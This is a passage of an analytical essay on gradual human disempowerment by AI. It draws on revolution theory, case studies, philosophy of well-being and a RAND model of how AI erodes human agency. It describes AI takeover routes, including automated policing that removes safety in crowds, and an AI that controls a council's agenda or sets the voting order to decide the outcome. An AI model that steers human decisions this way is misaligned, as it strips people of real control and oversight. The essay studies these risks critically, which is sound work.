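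If all ten had a threshold of 1, they would be much more willing to protest than either of those groups, but nobody would go first and the square would stay empty. It would also stay empty if all ten were perfectly content and had thresholds of 10, so a ruler watching the square couldn't tell the two towns apart. Scott made a similar point about the outward deference of slaves and peasants.

Kuran measured how close a quiet society is to revolution by taking the share of the public that would switch to the opposition and subtracting the rise in expected opposition needed to start the switch. In one of his examples, 80% of the public would side with the opposition if people expected more than 50% to do so, which gives a score of 0.3. If the opposition became better at rewarding its supporters, so that everyone would join once people expected more than 20% to, the score would be 0.8. Nobody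 openly supports the opposition in either case. In another example, a fifth of the population completely prefers the opposition in private, but still nobody sides with it in public.

### Why almost nobody sees it coming

In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure. He left the country 16 months later. Kuran reports that Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December, Khomeini's lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. In early 1917 Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older people like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion, which came within weeks.

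Even people with every reason to predict a revolt correctly can fail, because the information they need is in other people's heads. Sunstein, an American legal scholar, quotes a former Nazi who was asked about opposition to Hitler and replied, "How would anybody know what somebody else opposes or doesn't oppose?" People may not even know how large a protest would have to be for them to join until a crowd passes their door.

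A revolution seems inevitable afterwards because people describe grievances they had hidden. Former supporters of the regime also have good reason to say that they always hated it. Writers can then find evidence for almost any explanation. Kuran thought this was why historians overestimate what the participants could have known.

The theory has the opposite weakness, because nobody can observe thresholds in advance and someone can always suggest a set that fits what happened. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, describes how the same kind of model allows one event to have little effect and an identical one to set off a revolt. The theory can explain why revolts are hard to predict, but we can't use it to predict which quiet country will be next. However, it implies that people in a fragile regime should say different things in public and in private, which researchers can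 check. Chen and Yang found almost no such gap among their Beijing students.

### East Germany in 1989

In January 1989, East German leader Erich Honecker said the Berlin Wall would still be standing in 50 or even 100 years if the reasons for it remained. In a 1989 poll in the online archive German History in Documents and Images, only 23% of West Germans expected the division of Germany to end in the foreseeable future, 33% did not, and most of the rest were unsure. After East German local elections that May, officials announced that 98.85% of voters had approved the ruling party's list. Church and opposition groups had watched the counting in many polling stations and knew the figure was false.

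The growth of the protests largely fits Kuran's model. Stegmann explains that Hungary began opening its border with Austria in May, and thousands of East Germans on holiday in Hungary escaped to the West. The first protesters that autumn were mostly people who had applied to leave East Germany, a process that could take up to ten years and during which they could lose their careers. They had little left to lose, so their thresholds for protesting were low. The small opposition groups that had existed since the early 1980s, which wanted to reform socialism, played no major part at this stage.

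In Leipzig, several thousand people marched on 25 September, about 70,000 on 9 October and more than 200,000 by the end of the month. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made it fairly clear that his troops wouldn't intervene, which reduced the risk for everyone. In a survey early the next year, about three-quarters of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them. Kuran's later paper *Now out of Never* argues that East Europeans who hid their dislike of their governments had misled everyone, themselves included, about whether an uprising could succeed.

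The state youth research institute whose survey Kern and Hainmueller used had been asking apprentices anonymously how strongly they identified with East Germany. About half said strongly in 1985, but fewer than a fifth did in late 1988. The leadership kept such results secret and seems to have ignored them. A ruler who trusted anonymous surveys, or who could read people's private messages, would have had a warning.

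The East German case counts only partly against managed contentment. East Germans were well off by Soviet bloc standards, but they could compare their country with West Germany, which was richer and freer.

### Growth and unhappiness in the Arab world

Egypt's income per person, adjusted for purchasing power, grew by about a third between 2005 and 2010. Over the same period, the share of Egyptians Gallup classed as thriving fell from 29% to about 11%. In Tunisia, where income also rose, the share fell from 24% in 2008 to 14% in 2010. To count as thriving, people had to rate their present life at least 7 out of 10 and the life they expected in five years at least 8. The fall therefore partly measured lost hope, which fits Gurr's theory better than any income figure does.

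In December 2010 a Tunisian street trader, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after an official confiscated his goods. Tunisia's president fled within a month, and Egypt's resigned in February. Elena Ianchovichina, an economist at the World Bank, later argued that the old bargain had been breaking down for the middle class. Governments could no longer provide secure public jobs for educated young people, services were getting worse, and people increasingly needed connections or bribes. This could happen even as national income rose, because the gains went elsewhere.

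Low life satisfaction wasn't a reliable warning of revolt either, since people in many countries report being miserable for decades without rising up. The Arab figures are better evidence that growth statistics can hide discontent than that comfortable people revolt, because many Egyptians were poor.

### France in 1968 and Hong Kong in 2019

France in 1968 was a much better test. Its economy had grown by around 5% a year for a decade, and most people had never lived so well. On 15 March the journalist Pierre Viansson-Ponté wrote in *Le Monde* that the French were bored, and that their students worried mainly about whether women could visit men's rooms in the halls of residence. A week later students occupied an administrative building at Nanterre, outside Paris. By late May, rioters had built barricades in the Latin Quarter and between seven and ten million workers were on strike.

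Inglehart took the French revolt of May 1968 as evidence for his theory, and the students' slogans about imagination and self-management fit it well. Most of the strikers were workers, though, and the government ended the crisis largely by raising pay and calling an election. The minimum wage rose by about a third and other wages by about a tenth, and President de Gaulle's party and its allies won a huge majority in June. France was also a democracy, so voters could remove the government without a revolution. The case shows that comfortable people can become rebellious quickly, and also that money and a vote can quieten many of them.

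Hong Kong in 2019 was richer still, with an output of about $48,000 per person. The government proposed a law that would let it send suspects to mainland China for trial. Organisers claimed that nearly two million people marched on 16 June, out of a population of about 7.5 million. The police put the peak at 338,000, or about one resident in 22. Researchers led by Francis Lee questioned thousands of protesters in the streets. Most had been to university or college, and about half called themselves middle class. Beijing's supporters blamed expensive housing, but protesters more often said they wanted the bill withdrawn, an inquiry into the police, and real elections.

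The theories that depend on income don't explain this well. Many protesters thought they were about to lose freedoms they already had, and that this was their last chance to keep them. A ruler could avoid such a moment by removing freedoms slowly, or by ruling people who had never had any. In November pro-democracy candidates won more than four-fifths of the seats in local elections. The next year Beijing imposed a national security law, and the mass protests stopped. By then the police had arrested thousands of people, so the lack of mass protest since then is little evidence of what the public thinks.

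### The quiet of Singapore and the Gulf

Singapore's People's Action Party has governed since 1959, and in that time the country has gone from modest means to one of the highest incomes in the world. About four-fifths of residents live in state-built flats, and most of them own their homes. Singapore has had no unrest like that in Paris or Hong Kong since independence in 1965.

Singapore's ruling People's Action Party has won between about 60 and 87% of the vote in general elections since 1968. In 2025 it won just under 66%, so about a third of voters in one of the world's best-run states chose someone else in a secret ballot. Elections may help to keep the streets quiet by giving people who want change a way to say so. But the government has also detained opponents without trial, won ruinous libel cases against them and confined unlicensed protest to a corner of one park, so Kuran would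 hesitate to take the quiet as a sign of contentment.

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates stayed calm in 2011 while other Gulf governments announced emergency spending. Nearly nine-tenths of the people in each country are foreigners, who depend on work visas and can be deported if they protest, so the well-supplied citizens are a small, privileged minority. Some citizens still objected. In March 2011, 133 Emiratis signed a petition for an elected parliament with real powers. The state arrested several activists, and in 2013 a court convicted 69 government critics in a mass trial. A few dozen dissenters in such a rich country could be the harmless fringe that any society has, or they could be the people in Kuran's model with thresholds of zero, who protest even when no one else does.

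### Do rich autocracies last?

In 1997 Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi examined 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. Dictatorships became more likely to turn into democracies as they grew richer, but only up to about $6,000 per person in 1985 prices. Above that, they became more stable. Rich democracies almost never collapsed. Przeworski and Limongi concluded that wealth protects existing democracies but doesn't create new ones.

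However, few rich dictatorships remained after 1950 for them to study. Carles Boix and Susan Stokes replied in 2003 that most countries that had become rich had already turned democratic, and that data going back to the nineteenth century showed that income helped bring about democracy. In 2008 the economist Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues compared each country only with its own past and found no effect of income on democracy.

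Daniel Treisman reconciled some of these results in 2015. He found that growth helps a dictator survive in the short run, but that richer autocracies are more likely to become democratic after the dictator leaves office. This fits Caplan's view that succession is the weak point of tyrannies. If Treisman is right, prosperity has helped keep dictators in power for a lifetime at most, and a ruler that never left office, as an AI system might not, could avoid the succession that makes democracy more likely.

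### Soldiers who could refuse

All of these governments needed people to enforce their orders, and several fell when those people stopped. In Leipzig on 9 October, officials had brought in thousands of police, soldiers and factory militia, but the commanders let the march pass. *Excerpt from Behind the Berlin Wall* (Major, 2014) describes how, a month later, a border guard named Harald Jaeger ignored his orders and opened the gate to a huge crowd. East Germany fell despite having 47,000 border troops and a vast secret police. In Tunisia and Egypt, the armies declined to fight for their presidents.

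Bahrain had the larger crowd for its size, but its rulers survived. A well-known rule of thumb from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth says that non-violent campaigns succeed once 3.5% of the population takes part, and Armitage notes in *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change* that Bahrain passed that mark. Its security forces had recruited many Sunnis from abroad, who had few ties to the mostly Shia protesters. Kuran quotes Plato, who held that revolutions need a divided or defeated ruling class, and the economist Gordon Tullock, who remarked in 1987 that hopeless regimes like Albania's last as long as their elites stay united. Albania's communists lost power five years later, after the other governments of the Soviet bloc had fallen and soldiers had begun to desert.

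The French strikers had a different kind of leverage, because the factories stopped without them. Citizens of a fully automated country would have neither kind. The record is therefore better evidence about whether comfortable people still want a say than about whether they could get one. The evidence that they still want one is fairly encouraging, but it has two limits. People in East Germany, France and Hong Kong knew of a freer or better arrangement, and comfort had not lasted more than a generation or two in any of these places.

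Automated police would also change the outcome for the ten neighbours. Each person's risk usually falls as a crowd grows, because officers can't arrest everybody and may not want to. Machines that recognised every face could punish the ten-thousandth protester as surely as the first. In Kuran's formula, F(S) would stop rising with S, meaning that joining a large crowd would be no safer than joining a small one. The second neighbour might still be angry enough about her brother to join the first in the square, but her joining would give nobody else more reason to follow.

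## Whether a contented life without power is a good one

If a ruler kept a population so content that nobody had a grievance, it would be hard to say what had gone wrong, or whether anything had. Suppose Marta, who was born in the imagined country, spends her days with her children, her garden and an online game she loves. She has never voted on anything that mattered and has no wish to. Philosophers disagree about what her well-being consists of, meaning what makes her life good for her, as opposed to useful or admirable. Much of the disagreement concerns a thought experiment from 1974.

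### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick, in "The Experience Machine" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked readers to imagine that neuropsychologists could give them any experience they wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes on your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You would choose your experiences from a large library, coming out briefly every two years to choose the next two years' worth. Inside, you wouldn't know about the tank. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody outside would need you.

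Nozick expected readers to refuse to enter the experience machine, for three reasons. We want to do things, not only to feel as if we were doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, but he thought there would be no answer to whether someone who had spent years in the machine's tank was brave or kind. Finally, the machine would confine us to a world that people had made up. He then imagined other machines, including one that would turn you into whatever sort of person you wished to be and one that would produce any result in the world that you would have produced. He was most disturbed by "their living of our lives for us".

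That remark fits managed contentment better than the tank does. Marta's children and tomatoes are real, and she may know that AI systems run the country. She is out of touch with reality only in parts of her life, such as the game, or a friendship with an AI companion if the companion feels nothing for her. But machines now do much of what people once did for themselves, from settling disputes to writing laws.

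In 1989 Nozick changed the offer to a whole life in the machine and added a more familiar case. Few parents would wish their child a very satisfying life in which friends only pretended to admire the child's work and a seemingly faithful spouse had secret affairs. He did not object to using the machine for a while. He thought a machine that gave everybody the same illusion might be less objectionable, but still objectionable.

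His target was hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. If his argument works, it works equally well against any theory on which only experiences matter. In the careful version by Weijers and Nicholls (2018), a life in the machine would feel much better than a real one, yet most reasonable people say they would refuse it, even when told to ignore their duties to others. The best explanation for their refusal is that they value reality for its own sake, and the best explanation for their valuing it is that contact with reality is good for people. Neither step is certain, because most people might refuse the machine for some other reason, or might value something that isn't worth valuing.

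### What people choose when the story changes

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard looked for another reason by reversing the story. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door and tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He apologises and asks whether you want to be unplugged.

De Brigard asked undergraduates, in groups of 24, whether they would leave a simulated life and return to their real one. Of those told nothing about their real life, 54% chose to return, compared with 13% of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. The difference between 54% and 50% is a single student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports only the 13%, which makes the preference for the simulation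 look much stronger than it was, since few people would swap a pleasant life for a prison cell whatever they thought about reality.

De Brigard concluded that people value the life they already have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an irrational preference for leaving things as they are status quo bias. He still defends this reading in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), and adds that people may also be avoiding risk. But the man at the door is also asking people to give up everyone they know. In a similar story from Weijers (2013), *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, a philosopher wakes up in reality, meets his father and finds that this is not the man he knew as Dad. Someone who went back into the machine after that might do so more out of love than habit.

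In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers then tried to remove the biases one at a time. He first gave Nozick's own story to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality. About a third of those 66 gave reasons the story had ruled out, for example that the machine might go wrong. A cleaner version of the story raised the share choosing the machine by about 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger's life instead of the student's own raised it by another 12 percentage points.

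The last version also gave neither life the advantage of familiarity. A stranger called Boris learns that he has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one for good, and will forget having chosen. Just under 55% of the students said the machine would be better for him.

An earlier version of the Boris story is more relevant to power. In it, Boris would still make his own decisions inside the machine, whereas in the later one he would only feel as if he did. Of the 124 students who read the earlier version, 60% chose the machine, compared with 55% for the later one. That difference is small enough to be chance, especially as the two groups answered at different times, so the students don't seem to have cared much whether Boris's decisions were real. But Weijers didn't design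 the comparison to test this, and a student skimming the story could easily have missed the change.

In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill, and the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the pill changes the question, because someone who takes it still sees the world as it is and only feels better about it than the situation warrants. That objection is fair if the aim is to test hedonism, but the same difference makes the pill more useful for thinking about managed contentment, because Huxley's soma works in much the same way.

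Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested how much of people's attachment to reality is attachment to other people. He asked 140 Americans online about a permanent place in a machine that promised far more enjoyable experiences, and 42% thought they should accept. When he told another 101 that their friends and family had all gone into machines of their own, 68% thought they should accept. Marta's family would stay with her, so many people who refuse the machine would have less reason to refuse her life.

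### What survives of Nozick's argument

In all these stories except the Monaco one, life in the machine was at least as pleasant as reality, and usually much more so. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) pointed out that someone could therefore choose the machine while still thinking that reality matters, if they thought a large amount of pleasure mattered more. Rowland rewrote the Boris story so that both lives were equally happy. Of 81 people, 73 said Boris should choose the real one.

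The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. That is too harsh, since Rowland asked people to explain their choices and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had either ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Lin (2016), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, compares two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in a machine, and asks which is better for the person living it, rather than which people would choose. If the real one is better, hedonism is false. Neither life involves a change, so status quo bias can't affect the answer. Lin claims only that the comparison gives us some reason to reject hedonism.

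Weijers and Nicholls reply that Lin's comparison offers reality as a "freebie". Someone who is 99% sure that only experiences matter should still prefer the real life, because the remaining 1% favours it and nothing favours the other. The preference may therefore show no more than sensible caution. This objection works against using the comparison to measure how much reality is worth. It is less damaging to Lin's modest claim, because the people who answered Rowland mostly explained that reality mattered in itself, and few of them were probably calculating odds.

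It is also unclear whether anyone's reactions to such stories count as evidence. Defenders of the traditional argument have said that trained philosophers would react more reliably than students. Guido Löhr tested this in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019). He found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions of the story than other people, and that philosophers who preferred reality broke the story's rules about as often. Small changes in wording shift the answers by 10 or 20 percentage points, so no single percentage deserves much weight.

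The overall pattern is more consistent than any single result. When the two lives are equally happy, nearly everyone prefers the real one, and when life in the machine is much happier, people divide roughly in half. We should expect this if most people care about both happiness and reality. It counts against the view that only feelings matter, and against being sure that no amount of happiness could make up for losing touch with the world. Because the researchers asked about reality, their results are little evidence of how much happiness people would give up for a say in how their country is run.

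### Marta's life on three theories

A hedonist would say that Marta loses nothing by lacking power unless it makes her less happy, which it might. In 2000 the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer reported that people were more satisfied with their lives in Swiss cantons that gave citizens more rights to vote directly on laws, and that foreign residents, who couldn't vote, benefited less. But other economists later found no robust link in newer data. A hedonist could also worry that Marta's comforts might not last, or complain that she could be happier still. If research that would have given her another fifty healthy years stopped because nobody with influence wanted it, a hedonist would count those years as a serious loss, even though she never knew about them.

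Desire theorists hold that people's lives go well when they get what they want. Most people want to live in the real world, so philosophers have usually thought that this theory avoids Nozick's objection. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions this because some people would like to plug in. The theory implies that the machine would be good for them, which is not what most of Nozick's readers think.

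Managed contentment raises a harder problem, because a ruler may have created the desires being satisfied. Derek Parfit described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone gives you an addictive drug, and every morning afterward you wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose gives you no pleasure, but you have a lifetime's supply, so you can satisfy the desire every day. If well-being were the sum of satisfied desires, the drug would make your life much better, and hardly anyone believes that. A ruler who trained people to long for a nightly broadcast and then provided it would do them just as little good.

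Parfit's answer was to count only desires about one's life as a whole. You would prefer a life without the drug, so the drug makes your life worse. By the same reasoning, Ines's life is worse because her housing assistant talked her out of wanting a say in the budget, provided she had a settled wish to run her own affairs. Parfit's answer doesn't help with Marta, because she never had that wish, and the ruler could have shaped her view of her life as a whole along with her other desires.

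In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), the Canadian philosopher Wayne Sumner argued that well-being is happiness, in the sense of being satisfied with one's own life, as long as that satisfaction is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. Satisfaction is informed if learning more facts wouldn't change how the person feels about their life, and autonomous if it doesn't come from manipulation or an oppressive upbringing. A woman's happiness with a husband who secretly despises her is uninformed if she would mind finding out.

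Marta might pass the first requirement. If someone explained to her who runs the country and what earlier generations could do, she might still be content growing her tomatoes. The second is harder to apply. Everyone's upbringing shapes what they want, including the upbringing of people who love democracy, so we need a way to tell an oppressive upbringing from an ordinary one. A reasonable test is whether her teachers hid things from her, punished questions, or chose her lessons because contented children would be easier to rule. If they did none of this, and her society just stopped caring about politics, Sumner's theory gives no clear reason to doubt that her life is good.

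According to objective list theories, certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Nozick came close to this view in 1989, when he wrote that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it". On these theories, what Marta lacks depends on the list. John Finnis (1980) included knowledge, play, friendship, the experience of beauty and the use of one's own judgement in shaping one's life. Marta has most of these, though an AI companion may be a poor substitute for a friend, and she would lose the use of her own judgement if an assistant made all her decisions.

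Martha Nussbaum's list includes being able to take part effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. She offers the list as a minimum that justice requires, not as a complete account of well-being, and she thinks people are owed the opportunity to take part, whether or not they use it. On her account, someone who could vote effectively but stays at home to garden has what they are owed. Marta lacks that opportunity, because no vote of hers or anyone else's could move the data centres.

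This is the clearest verdict against Marta's life, but it implies that she is badly off for lacking something she has never missed and wouldn't use. A defender of the list can reply that we often make such judgments, for instance about a child who doesn't want to learn to read. This reply is weaker than it looks, because reading soon gives the child pleasures and abilities that she will value, and we can't promise Marta that politics will do the same.

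### The case for accepting it

A defender of Marta's life could point out that most people who have ever lived had no say in how their country was run. Medieval peasants didn't choose their kings, and women in nearly every country could not vote until the twentieth century. Even today, a voter in a large democracy will almost certainly never decide a national election. Many people without power loved their families, did good work and died thinking they had lived well, and most of them would have envied Marta. If a life without power were a bad one, almost every life so far would have been bad, including theirs.

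Her defender could add, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out, that human rulers are often selfish and incompetent. People in Marta's country would also vote to keep the arrangement, so it would be odd to overrule them in the name of self-government.

De Brigard's reversed story gives some reason to discount that vote. People tend to keep the life they know, so a majority for the arrangement might mean only that they were used to it. But we are used to our own arrangement too, and the same bias may explain some of our dislike of theirs. In 2006 Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect this kind of bias. If someone thinks that having less of something would be bad but denies that having more would be good, they need to explain why they think the present amount is best.

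Opponents of managed contentment can pass this test if they also want ordinary people to have more influence than they have now, as many do. Others might say that power stops being worth having once using it means spending every evening in meetings. They would have to explain why the right amount is close to what citizens of today's democracies have, rather than closer to none.

The appeal to history is strong when applied to Marta's own life. A peasant in 1300 gained nothing from the fact that her descendants would one day vote, and if her life could be good without power, so can Marta's. But the two societies differ. The peasant's lord needed her labour and feared her neighbours, and human beings still made the decisions, however badly. A few people held power in 1300, and over the following centuries it passed to others. Nobody in Marta's country holds power, and nobody can gain it if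 the arrangement is permanent.

### One person's life and humanity's future

The objection can also concern humanity as a whole rather than the individual. Bostrom and Ord define an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or anything else that permanently destroys most of what humanity could have become. By that definition, a future can be pleasant for everyone in it and still be a catastrophe, which is why Ord's list of dystopias includes one that its inhabitants want.

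Bostrom (2013) calculated that if a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, each for about a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Suppose that people could also have settled a thousand similar planets, but contented humanity never leaves Earth because nobody wants to. The future would then hold about a thousandth of the lives it could have held. Someone who thinks that happy lives add value in proportion to their number would say that 99.9% of the possible value had been lost. Someone who judges a future by how well its people live on average might say that no value had been lost.

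A third group thinks both sums miss the point. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson held that we have reason to make people happy but not to make happy people. The settlers who never exist aren't worse off, because there is nobody to be worse off. Parfit noticed that the same reasoning also applies to people who do exist. If history had left Marta's country freer, different couples would have met and had different children, and she would never have been born. So if her life is worth living, she can't complain that the loss of power made it worse. Parfit thought one outcome can be worse than another even when it is worse for nobody, and anyone who calls a contented future a catastrophe probably has to agree with him.

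A hedonist who adds up happiness across everyone and a follower of Nussbaum would both object to Marta's country if it stayed on one planet. The hedonist would call it a disaster, but he would call it a triumph if the machines filled the galaxy with contented people who had no power at all. The follower of Nussbaum would object even more to that future, because it would deny political control to far more people.

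Critics also object to the word "catastrophe" because it seems perverse to put a happy world in the same class as extinction, and a moral theory that does so may have gone wrong. Part of the answer is that Ord and Bostrom are measuring how far a future falls short of what was possible, not how it would feel to its inhabitants. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel described a parallel case in 1970, in which a brain injury reduces an intelligent man to the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian meets all his needs, and he doesn't mind his condition. Most of us still think something terrible has happened to him, because of the adult he was and could have gone on being.

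Unlike Nagel's patient, Marta had no earlier life to lose, so if the comparison works, it works for humanity as a whole, which once ran its own affairs. Some philosophers will reject that comparison because humanity has no mind of its own and can be harmed only through what happens to its members. Even those who accept it should allow for degrees. A future that reached a thousandth of its potential and one that reached two-thirds would both fall short, but only the first would clearly be a catastrophe, and nobody knows how to measure the fraction.

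### Whose values?

Marta might find all of this insulting, because outsiders who had never met her would be calling her world a ruin for lacking things they valued. Missionaries and colonial officials used to talk about other people's lives in the same way, and they were often wrong about what those people lacked. Sumner thought we should accept a person's own judgement of their life unless we have evidence that the judgement is uninformed or not autonomous, and disapproving of the life is not such evidence.

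Those who call her world a catastrophe can make two replies. One is that judging a life or a society is different from interfering with it. A doctor can think a patient is making a mistake by refusing treatment and still respect the refusal.

The other argument concerns moral mistakes. In 1700, most educated Europeans saw nothing very wrong with slavery. If a kind and efficient system had fixed the values of that year in place and kept people comfortable, slavery might never have ended, and most free people would have been satisfied. We have no reason to think our own values are the first without serious errors, and people who can't change how they are governed can't correct the errors they discover. This argument doesn't rely on any particular view of the good life, so it is harder to dismiss as an outsider's taste. Marta's defender could answer that wise machines might notice moral errors,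 such as slavery, sooner than people do. Perhaps they would, but if the machines were mistaken, the people living under them couldn't overrule them.

The charge of imposing values is also stronger after people have handed over power than before. People deciding today whether to hand it over are choosing for themselves and their descendants, and they must rely on their own values whichever way they choose. Someone who came to Marta's country two hundred years later to give its people back their power would be overruling the only people who could be consulted.

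## What people would need to take power back

Marta's grandchildren might one day want a say in running their country. To get it, they would need a motive, a belief that another arrangement could work, the ability to act and then to govern, and a time when an attempt could succeed. They wouldn't need all four at the start. Research on protest movements suggests that people can rebuild some of these within weeks, though others may take decades.

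### Which conditions can come later

Sociologists once explained protest mainly by how frustrated people were. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977), McCarthy and Zald objected that this assumed too close a link between grievances and the rise and fall of movements. They thought almost any society had enough discontent to support a movement, provided that somebody organised it well and an established group backed it with money and influence. If so, people who aren't protesting might only lack staff, funds and places to meet. This is encouraging, but it assumes that people are discontented, and managed contentment would remove that discontent.

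*Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement* (McAdam, 1998) introduces a new edition of the book in which McAdam challenged this theory. He accepted that organisation matters, but he thought people's view of their situation can change even when the situation doesn't. He used the term cognitive liberation for when people stop seeing an arrangement as legitimate or unalterable and come to believe they can change it. This leads to protest if they also have their own organisations and politics has become more favourable. Both conditions developed between 1930 and 1954, as many Black southerners moved to cities, federal courts began to rule against segregation, and Black churches, colleges and civil rights groups grew.

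In December 1955 police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Activists called a boycott within days, and churches organised the car pools that kept it going for 381 days. The bus company lost most of its income because most of its passengers had been Black. The boycott ended after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated buses, and its success changed what others thought possible. When four students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in February 1960, students in about fifty other cities copied them within two months.

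People who start with little ability can also build it. In 1957 activists opened a night school on Johns Island, off South Carolina, for adults who couldn't read well enough to pass the state's literacy test for voters. The teacher was a beautician who had never taught before, and many of her pupils registered to vote within months.

Black southerners had never been content with segregation, so these examples don't show a lost motive returning. American women in the 1960s are a closer parallel. The pollster George Gallup surveyed them for *The Saturday Evening Post* in 1962 and reported that few people were as happy as a housewife. Yet about nine in ten hoped their daughters would not lead the same life and wanted them to marry later and get more education. By the end of the decade, women in many cities were meeting in small groups to compare their experiences, and many learned that what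 they had taken for a personal failing was common. In polls, the share of women who favoured efforts to strengthen women's position rose from about 40% in 1970 to 57% in 1974.

People who call themselves happy can therefore still want something better for their children. But these women could see men who had what they lacked, and employers were hiring more women every year. Citizens of an automated country who were all equally powerless would see no fellow citizens with more power, and employers would not be hiring more of them.

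Ability probably takes longest to rebuild when a whole community has lost it. Researchers at MIT modelled how AI affects a community's stock of general knowledge, which only continued human learning can sustain. In their model, modestly accurate AI leaves people better off on balance, but very accurate AI gives them so little reason to learn that the stock can pass a tipping point and collapse. Nobody has observed such a collapse. If one happened, people might regain their motive and belief in a week but still need twenty years to train engineers, and by then the chance to take power back could be gone.

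Openings are the hardest condition for people to create once nobody needs their work, since a boycott like Montgomery's would cost the ruler nothing. Rivalry among the powerful might still create an opening. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a blog post replying to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that AI systems in China and America are unlikely to collude much, just as rich people don't collude much across borders. Rival systems might look for human allies. But a system under pressure from a rival might also decide it couldn't afford to feed people, and the argument doesn't apply if one side has already won.

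### How long a small chance takes to matter

Every year there is some chance that the conditions come together. If that chance is always 1%, the arrangement has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of lasting a millennium. Any arrangement with a constant chance of ending will eventually end, however small that chance is. At 0.1% a year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost none of lasting ten thousand.

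The result is different if the chance shrinks. Let it start at h a year and halve every T years. The probability that recovery never comes is then about

e^(−hT / ln 2)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. With h at 1% and T at 25 years, this comes to about 0.7. Of a hundred such countries, about thirty would recover, most of them in the first fifty years, and the other seventy never would. If the chance began at 5%, the probability of permanence would be only about 16%, so the early decades matter a great deal. Sienicki and Sienicki's Q, the probability that people keep or regain their influence, would be about 0.3 for a country that had already lost power and whose chance began at 1% and halved every 25 years. If the chance stayed constant, Q would be 1.

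For the loss of power to be permanent, the yearly chance of people taking it back must also fall fast enough. If that yearly chance took a century to halve, then two centuries to halve again, then four, and so on, the arrangement would have a 10% chance of surviving 900 years and would still end eventually.

The loss of power is therefore permanent only if the chance of recovery keeps falling quickly, which managed contentment is supposed to ensure. The chance of recovery in a given year is the chance of an opening multiplied by the chance that people can use it. If openings come in 5% of years and people could use one in five of them, the yearly chance is 1%. Openings might stay that common, because machines break and rulers quarrel. But people would become less likely to be able to use them if each generation knew less and minded the loss of power less than the one before, and everyone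 who remembers governing eventually dies.

Nobody knows any of these numbers, and years without a recovery are only weak evidence about them. If an observer starts out thinking the yearly chance of a recovery is equally likely to be 1% or zero, then after a century without one she should still think there is about a 27% probability that the chance is 1%.

### Counting who can decide

If people's chance of regaining power can shrink unnoticed, they need a way to detect the change. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose one in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research organisation RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, and their central idea is the decisive coalition. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) defines this as a set of voters who get their way between any two options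 whenever they all agree; if the set has only one member, that voter is a dictator.

On a town council of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle any question. A group that can do this is a decisive coalition, and it is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive, so the council has ten minimal coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux's three measures are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. If the town gives two of the five seats to AI systems, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one is entirely human, and three consist of one human and both AI systems. The size of the coalitions hasn't changed, so someone who tracked only size would miss the change.

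Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement. Under human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions, as when a council shrinks from five members to three and leaves the rest of the work to software. Under AI agenda control, an AI system needs no vote because it chooses which options the voters see. Four of five councillors might prefer a clinic to a data centre, but if the system that prepares their papers lists only a data centre and a car park, all five may vote for the data centre. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes, because people don't know about the options the system has left out.

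An AI system could also steer the council without hiding anything. Suppose one councillor ranks three projects A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A majority of the three prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whoever sets the order of the votes can make any project win. To get B, the system puts A against C first, which C wins, and then C against B, which B wins.

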